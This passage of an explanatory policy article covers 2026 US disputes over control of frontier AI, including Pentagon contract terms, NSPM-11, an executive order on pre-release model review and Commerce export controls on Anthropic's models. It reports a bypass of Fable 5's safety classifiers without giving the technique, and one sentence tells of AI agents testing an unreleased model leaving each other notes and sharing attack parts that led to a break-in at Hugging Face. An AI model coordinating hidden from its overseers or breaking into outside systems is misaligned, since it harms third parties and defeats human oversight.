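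Congress might settle the issue first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a LessWrong post by a spectator at Lin's July hearing, described language in a pending defence bill that would bar officials from designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms. If the final text amended only section 3252, officials could still use the route that the D.C. Circuit has approved.

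### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's agreement is the best comparison because the company published the main clauses. OpenAI listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits, yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms on the day it punished Anthropic. OpenAI added stronger surveillance language on 2 March.

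| Subject | Terms Anthropic wanted to keep | Clauses OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
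| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Other decisions | No separate limit in dispute | No high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules |

The clauses on weapons differ the most. Anthropic's limit would have applied even if the law permitted a fully autonomous weapon, while OpenAI's applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't flatly ban weapons that select their own targets. If Pentagon policy allows a weapon to operate without human control, OpenAI's clause doesn't clearly forbid it.

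Besides relying on the clause, OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, while its own models run only in the cloud. Cloud-only deployment makes such use less practical, especially where an enemy can jam the connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send the instruction to a drone.

OpenAI obtained more than a general promise to obey the law on surveillance. The March language covers "commercially acquired" information, which was Amodei's main example of surveillance that the law permits, so the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some contractual limit on purchased data. But the clause prohibits "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and the department might argue that this does not cover information about Americans collected incidentally in a search for foreigners. The clause also opens by referring to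 applicable laws, which could help a government lawyer argue that it forbids only what is already illegal.

It's also unclear whether the contract's limits would hold if the rules changed. OpenAI said its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published text partly supports this. It cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. An unpublished part of the contract may settle the question.

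OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and had told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply-chain risk. It said it didn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal. A likely reason is that Anthropic wanted limits of its own where it thought the government's rules were inadequate, while OpenAI mostly accepted those rules as the limit and relied on its own filters and cleared staff to notice violations.

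### Google and xAI

Press accounts from February reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. According to Axios, Google would have to accept it too before Gemini could move onto classified systems. These accounts did not give the wording of either company's contract. Google later reached an agreement for classified networks, so it likely accepted the standard in some form, though it could have negotiated extra clauses like OpenAI's.

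OpenAI, Google and xAI lifted their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, but an any-lawful-use clause doesn't by itself require a developer to do so. The model may still refuse a lawful task because of its training. If Osprey's maker signs such a clause and Osprey then declines to help plan an air strike, the Pentagon could complain that it isn't getting what it paid for. The maker could answer that it had agreed to allow lawful uses but hadn't promised that the model would carry them out. Whether that answer succeeds depends on the contract's other terms about the model.

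### NSPM-11

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals with this gap between permission and performance. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Section 2(c) is about control over the system, and the memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use".

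Under section 2(c), agencies must ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The condition about knowledge and approval may apply to all three actions or only to modification. If it applies only to modification, a developer could not be allowed to have the power to switch off such a system, even if the government agreed to it.

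Taken literally, the word "capability" in section 2(c) gives agencies a reason to prefer their own copy of a model, or a copy in a classified cloud, over ordinary hosted access. A contract can forbid Osprey's maker to turn Osprey off, but the maker can still do so as long as it runs the servers. In practice, agencies may settle for a contractual promise, since the text allows the use of contract clauses.

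Anthropic's classified deployment may already have met much of this standard, if the company is right that it couldn't reach Claude after installation. OpenAI's arrangement fits less well in some ways, because OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its filters and has said it could end the contract if the government broke its terms. A filter that blocks a military request prevents at least that one use. To satisfy section 2(c), OpenAI might need the Pentagon's approval for each important change to its filters. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI and the Pentagon have revised the agreement since June.

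Under section 3(b), the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads must, as far as the law permits, direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This also applies to companies that serve an agency only as subcontractors. Anthropic had reached many military users through Palantir, so an order limited to direct contracts would have left out much of its military business.

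One refusal during negotiations is probably not a repeated pattern. The memorandum allows termination for default as well as for the government's convenience. Default is worse for the supplier, which may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. But a company that openly declines a clause before signing hasn't broken a contract. Default would fit better if Osprey's maker had promised uninterrupted service and then shut Osprey down during an operation.

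Agency heads may grant fixed-term waivers of up to one year where the relationship is necessary for national security. Examples include operational needs, threat intelligence and "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore keep testing a company's model while refusing to use it for ordinary work. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The text doesn't mention renewal, so an agency that wanted to keep the supplier longer would presumably need a new waiver.

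Experts agreed that the memorandum was a response to Anthropic but disagreed about how it might affect the lawsuits. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost in court, by providing a new basis for cancelling Anthropic's contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thought it was meant to address the next dispute and the government's dependence on single suppliers.

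The memorandum also leaves open who decides what is lawful. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, raised this question in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, and argued that Congress should set the limits. Section 2(d) forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that doesn't address Amodei's example, in which an agency lawfully buys the data. The memorandum also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, which could change what counts as a lawful autonomous weapon. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the Pentagon could then expand its permitted uses by changing its own policy, without renegotiating the contract.

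NSPM-11 doesn't change existing contracts by itself. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that it expected agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. Tillipman said she was waiting to see what the power to drop a contractor would look like "in a clause". A clause that only requires notice before an update would put little burden on a developer, but one that lets the Pentagon reject an update, keep the old version and use it after the contract ends would give the government much of the control it would have if it held the weights.

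## What does the June 2026 executive order ask developers to do?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 three days before he signed NSPM-11. Section 3 of the order covers models that nobody outside the developer has used yet, whereas the memorandum covers systems that agencies already depend on. A developer can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives agencies access for up to 30 days and helps them choose which organisations get the model next. The detailed terms are in a separate framework, which the White House finished in the summer and kept secret.

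### From benchmark to trusted partners

The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a benchmarking process, meaning a set of tests of a model's cyber abilities, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, led the work. If Osprey's maker were about to finish a new version that was much better at breaking into computers, the agencies' threshold would determine whether that version was covered.

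The benchmarking process is classified. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn from them what worries the NSA. But the secrecy may also leave Osprey's maker not knowing what result would make Osprey a covered model. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The NSA director sets the threshold for covered models and probably also decides whether each model meets it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order has the agencies "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, which strictly covers only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the clause to cover the decision on each model too. The order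 names nobody else to make that decision, which supports this reading.

The NSA can hardly test Osprey without access to it, so its developer has to share some access before the model is designated a covered frontier model. But the 30-day limit and the order's protections for developers apply to access to covered frontier models, so they don't yet cover Osprey. A careful developer would want the same protections in writing for the initial check.

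If the director designates Osprey, agencies can have it for up to 30 days. The order doesn't specify what they should do in that time. It also gives them no power to reject Osprey, delay its launch or make the company fix anything. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that could help design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

The maker and the government also choose trusted partners together, so that defenders should get to use Osprey first. A bank could use it to search its own software for security holes, then fix them before criminals have a model as good. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that agencies might help to get covered models.

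The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for resolving disagreements. If Osprey's maker wants to include its biggest customer and officials object, the order gives neither side the final decision. The maker still controls the model, so it could include the customer anyway, but that would annoy officials it may need later.

### Thirty days before what?

In the Federal Register text, the 30-day period counts back from the date when developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners", which comes before public release. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) refers to government access "up to 30 days before release", which most people would take to mean public release.

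Suppose Osprey's developer plans to release the model to selected banks and utilities on 31 March and to the public on 1 June. The order provides for government access from 1 March. Under the mistaken reading, agencies would first get access on 2 May, a month after the banks, and would have no say in which banks received the model.

The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage may last, and it doesn't cover a developer that skips it and sells Osprey to everyone at once. In that case, officials would presumably count back from the launch. The unpublished framework may also have changed the starting point for the count, because press accounts of it mention only a 30-day review before release.

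Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, describes an earlier draft under which developers would share their models at least 90 days before public release and also give access to certain providers of critical infrastructure. President Trump was due to sign the order the next day, but the White House cancelled the ceremony. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him about the voluntary review.

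Drafting resumed soon after the cancellation. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), government files include a seven-page draft dated 24 May. The draft's official description mentions a discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows.

The draft's 90 days became 30 in the order, but the difference may be smaller in practice because the two periods end at different points. On the dates above, agencies would get Osprey 92 days before the public does, about as early as under the draft. But the order sets a maximum ("up to" 30 days), whereas the draft set a minimum ("at least" 90). The order also doesn't provide for agencies to keep their access during the partner stage, which lasts two months in this example.

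### What the disclaimer rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials can still restrict a model under other laws, because section 5(a) preserves those powers. The Commerce Department therefore didn't contradict the text of the order when it used its export control powers against two of Anthropic's models ten days after the signing.

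Just Security argued that the disclaimer in section 3(c) concedes very little, because it mostly gives up a power the president didn't have. A president can't create a licensing system without authority from a statute, and the order invokes none for this purpose. On this view, the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

Osprey's maker could still cite the disclaimer in section 3(c) if an official claimed that the order required the company to submit the model. It couldn't sue based on the order alone, though, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. For the same reason, if an agency leaked Osprey's secrets, the maker couldn't enforce the order's promise of confidentiality and would need to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

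The administration has described the order as limited. In a statement quoted by PBS, it denied "conducting oversight of all new models" and said such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. That description fits section 3, which concerns only models with strong cyber abilities. Critics were more worried about powers outside that section. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the order nominally created a voluntary programme but in practice set up involuntary preapproval. It cited the restrictions on Anthropic and the limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which followed a government request.

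### The August framework

Section 3 of the order left the practical rules to a framework due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so some are working partly from memory.

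Semafor reported that officials told companies at the meeting that they wouldn't publish the framework but would hold a public event later that month to promote it. The official who spoke to Axios implied that the text was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran a discussion of it, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House science office responded in September with 132 pages. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), officials had blacked out nearly everything except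 the names of a few people involved.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of another 30 records, despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government's list at least confirms that the framework exists, as a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

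The government cited three exemptions to justify withholding the text. One covers classified information, which fits poorly with the official's remark in August unless somebody classified the text later or only part of it is classified. Another protects the government's internal deliberations, but a court might doubt that it applies to a finished document that officials have already shown to several companies.

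As of early November the government hadn't released the framework, and it isn't known to have done so since.

Public information about the terms comes from people briefed at the meetings. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review the models and encouraged companies to submit ones that are nearly ready for release. The terms also include secure storage and detailed access logs.

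If the sources described the framework correctly, it covers fewer kinds of developer than the order, because it exempts open models and the order does not. It may also cover more kinds of danger, since "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, while the order bases the designation on cyber abilities alone.

Companies were still unsure about the definition a month later. One source told Axios that the government was in effect saying "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026). Companies also didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models. It wasn't clear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

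There is no official list of participants either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. She names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, adds Microsoft. Agreeing at a meeting is weaker than signing a document or handing over a model, and neither account identifies any model that a company had submitted.

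### The September accord

On 29 September, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, and six companies signed a commitment. Mascellino and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

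These are almost certainly two names for one document. Both accounts list Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Both also describe four measures agreed on the same day and mention controls on a model's "capabilities and alignment" and on models that hack into systems. No reporter has noted a second agreement, which would be unlikely if two agreements shared this much.

A signatory agrees to monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator both check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

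None of this obliges a company to share a model with the government. The outside auditor would probably need some access to the company's models, but the auditor can be a private firm. A company might ask CAISI to do the audit, though nothing in the published summaries requires it. The accord also creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies accepted that Congress might later write the measures into law.

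The accord covers a period that the order mostly leaves out. Its controls apply from training onwards, when a model may already be dangerous, whereas the order has agencies see a model in the last weeks before the developer's partners get it. According to Nolan's summary of a conference talk by OpenAI researchers, AI agents testing an unreleased OpenAI model began leaving each other notes in early May and later shared parts of attacks, leading up to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government review of a nearly finished model could easily come too late to catch something like that.

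Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the commitment as a step towards self-regulation. Self-regulation depends a good deal on whether the auditors publish anything, but the summaries mention only reports to the board.

### Gaps in coverage

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that dangerous models could escape review even if every major developer took part, because the definition might be too narrow or the review too short. It also noted that the order provides no new money. Thirty days may be enough to run prepared tests, but it is a short time to discover an ability nobody thought to test for.

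But a longer review would mean more weeks in which only the government has Osprey and hospitals and banks can't use it to repair their software. If a competitor in another country is about to release a similar model, the delay could do more harm than a missed flaw. CAISI's agreements also allow testing after release, so agencies could still find a problem later that they missed in March.

The framework reportedly exempts open models, which is harder to defend on security grounds because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A check before release is therefore most useful for these models.

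One explanation for exempting open models is that the framework could never have dealt with the Chinese ones, which worry Washington most, because their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But this doesn't explain why American open models are exempt, since their developers might well agree to a review. Nolan reports that some of them don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

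It is unclear whom the exemption helps. It spares open developers a review, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought it could help Chinese open-source companies. But smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the related complaint that mostly big companies have seen the secret rules. Developers that haven't seen the terms also can't sensibly decide whether to accept them.

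### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. Londoño also told PBS that giving one official so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent", although he considered the order a step in the right direction overall.

The Federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a company might qualify because it runs a water system but not because it has good connections.

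The criteria for partners would be easy to write and would reveal little. The outside assessors would help less than the proposal suggests. They would be independent of Osprey's maker, but the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, is a major funder of these centres. They might catch a badly designed test, but they would be in a weaker position to object if the director stretched the definition to cover a company the administration disliked.

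The best defence of giving the NSA director so much discretion is that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold mainly by the computing used to train a model. That was easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing, so any fixed threshold gradually comes to cover the wrong models. The director can avoid this problem by revising the threshold every few months, without waiting for Congress.

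This is a good reason to keep the threshold flexible, and perhaps to keep the tests secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. The White House could publish how a company applies, how long each stage takes and how to contest a decision without revealing the test questions. It could still change those rules at any time, as long as it published the new version.

### Proposals for Congress

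*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the secret framework and the export restrictions together amount to licensing, and calls for Congress to take over. It warns that an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, but nothing in the order's text would prevent it. Conner wrote both this article and the one in Lawfare, so they aren't independent support for the claim.

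He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and he wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Such a law would give Osprey's maker rights it lacks under the order. But it would also make the restriction compulsory, which the order's supporters could fairly call more intrusive than a review that a company is free to decline.

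Some critics on the right also worry about licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the administration seemed set to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. He and Conner would probably disagree about what should replace it.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight of frontier models into a civilian-led framework. Lori Trahan, a House sponsor, argued that oversight belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian agency could publish its rules and answer to Congress in open hearings. The agency would still need the NSA for the classified cyber tests, unless Congress paid for it to build comparable expertise.

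## What happened when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models?

The government had not finished the framework that the June order called for when it first restricted a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreigner access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised closer cooperation. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 organisations before anyone else. No court is known to have ruled on whether Lutnick had the power to impose the licence requirement.

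### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used, including classifiers that block requests or answers that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix security flaws in software.

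By then, US officials, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

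Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

The two sides gave different accounts of the phone calls that followed on Friday 12 June. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response, and another source said Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix a problem. Both accounts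 may be partly true, because a company that asks for evidence before withdrawing a new product could look reckless to an official who thinks the product is a weapon.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

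The letter left Americans free to use both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that shutting the models down for everyone might also have served a political purpose. It may have, but with prison terms at stake, lawyers would obviously have advised a shutdown that Friday evening. The NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

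### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). On this view, anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards would have the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5.

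Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing of the kind. It said the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

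This is good evidence that the particular answers were harmless, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a tester who gets past a filter with an easy request hasn't learned what the model would do with a harder one. Anthropic answered that it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. This "safety margin" was larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, so a minor bypass could unblock some innocent work without reaching anything dangerous. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the Amazon technique only unblocked innocent work. Amazon said it didn't share the details of its discussions with governments, and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the model's full cyber abilities.

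In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026), the lobbyist who later commented on the August framework, described two possible standards behind the dispute. The government might control a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do, or simply because the model has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addresses only the first concern. The second standard could cover almost any frontier model, but Hoefer thought there was a serious argument for it, since a government can't take an ability back once it has spread.

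Commerce didn't restrict the weaker models that passed Anthropic's test, so it evidently wasn't applying the second standard to everyone. But officials could have had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 was the same model behind a filter. A way around that filter could matter more than a similar way around GPT-5.5's, even if the first people to use it found nothing new.

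There may have been another reason for the letter. Hoefer mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He wouldn't confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were made elsewhere in the department, and pointed to CAISI.

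### The new safeguard and the return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter. The company worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier has also increased the number of harmless programming requests that get blocked. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

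The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a bypass nobody had thought of yet. Anthropic conceded that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it seems to conflict with the letter, because Kessler cited CAISI's assessments. CAISI may not have tested the old safeguards until after 12 June. Its researchers may also have thought them strong by industry standards but still inadequate for such a capable model. CAISI's own account would help settle this, but officials had reportedly told the office that month to stop publishing evaluations.

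Access to the models returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a new letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, but Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

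On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic didn't immediately reopen Mythos 5 to all its previous users, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign members of Glasswing. Officials still had some influence over who could use the model after the licence requirement ended.

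### The letter's two legal grounds

Lutnick's first legal basis was a provision on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1). It lets the commerce secretary impose "interim controls" before publishing a full regulation. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, expressly allows Lutnick to impose an interim control by informing a person that an export needs a licence, so a letter was an acceptable form. But he can use this power only for technology that the government has already identified as essential to national security. That identification must come from an interagency process that includes public notice and comment.

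On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, why it thought it could skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told the July hearing that the department's is-informed letter had gone through no interagency review and that such letters didn't need one. He may be right about the letters, but that doesn't answer the members' question about identifying the technology. Unless an earlier process had already covered models like Fable 5, the emerging-technology basis for the restrictions looks weak.

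The secretary also may not use the same provision to control anything covered by a set of exceptions in sanctions law, one of which protects "informational materials". The statute expressly applies that exception to interim controls, though the export regulations may lack it in general, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says. A developer could therefore argue that a model, or at least its answers, counts as informational material. No court is known to have decided this question.

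The second ground was the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on military intelligence, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under it, officials can require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few countries under stricter controls, such as Iran and North Korea.

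One advantage of this ground is that the danger is plausible. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. A Russian officer could also sign up from London under a false name, so a control limited to users in Russia would be easy to avoid.

The rule fits the letter's scope less well. Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner in the world, including a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for this. The rule concerns the intelligence branches of foreign armed forces, so it offers no direct basis for keeping the model from ordinary criminals. The licensing process was also unlikely to help foreign customers, because the bureau reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

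### Is hosted access an export?

Even if both grounds were sound, they would apply only to exports and transfers. Anthropic's weights stayed on its own servers or those of its cloud providers. If a French student in Boston asks the hypothetical Osprey to check an essay, she receives comments on the essay but no part of the model.

For foreigners inside the United States, the export rules apply only to the "release" of technology or source code, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Harvard essay argues that using a hosted model isn't a release. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau had also told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when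 Mayer Brown wrote about the letter.

Commerce could reply that a user can extract some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation, which involves sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations don't treat handing over that version as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic but doesn't settle the question, since distilling a model may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program.

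Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the government's authority was at least plausible. He considered three things it might be controlling:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, and Anthropic might need some of those employees to fix the problem.
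- **Dangerous answers.** Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify, while comments on an essay wouldn't.
- **All access to the running model.** This has the weakest basis, and the government would have to justify it as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

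The letter took the third approach, naming the two models without mentioning particular kinds of answer. A narrower letter about the weights might have been easy for Lutnick to defend, but it wouldn't have stopped any ordinary customers from using Fable 5.

Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, though legislators also write bills to settle doubts about whether an agency already has a power, and the Senate hadn't passed this one by the end of June.

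On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company used Fable 5 and said that losing it was eroding its viability as a business. It argued that no statute gave Commerce this authority and that Congress would have to grant such a major power clearly. It also relied on the exception for informational materials.

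Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Commerce therefore avoided a ruling and could send a similar letter to another developer without having to account for a loss in court. Diana Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules.

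### What Anthropic promised

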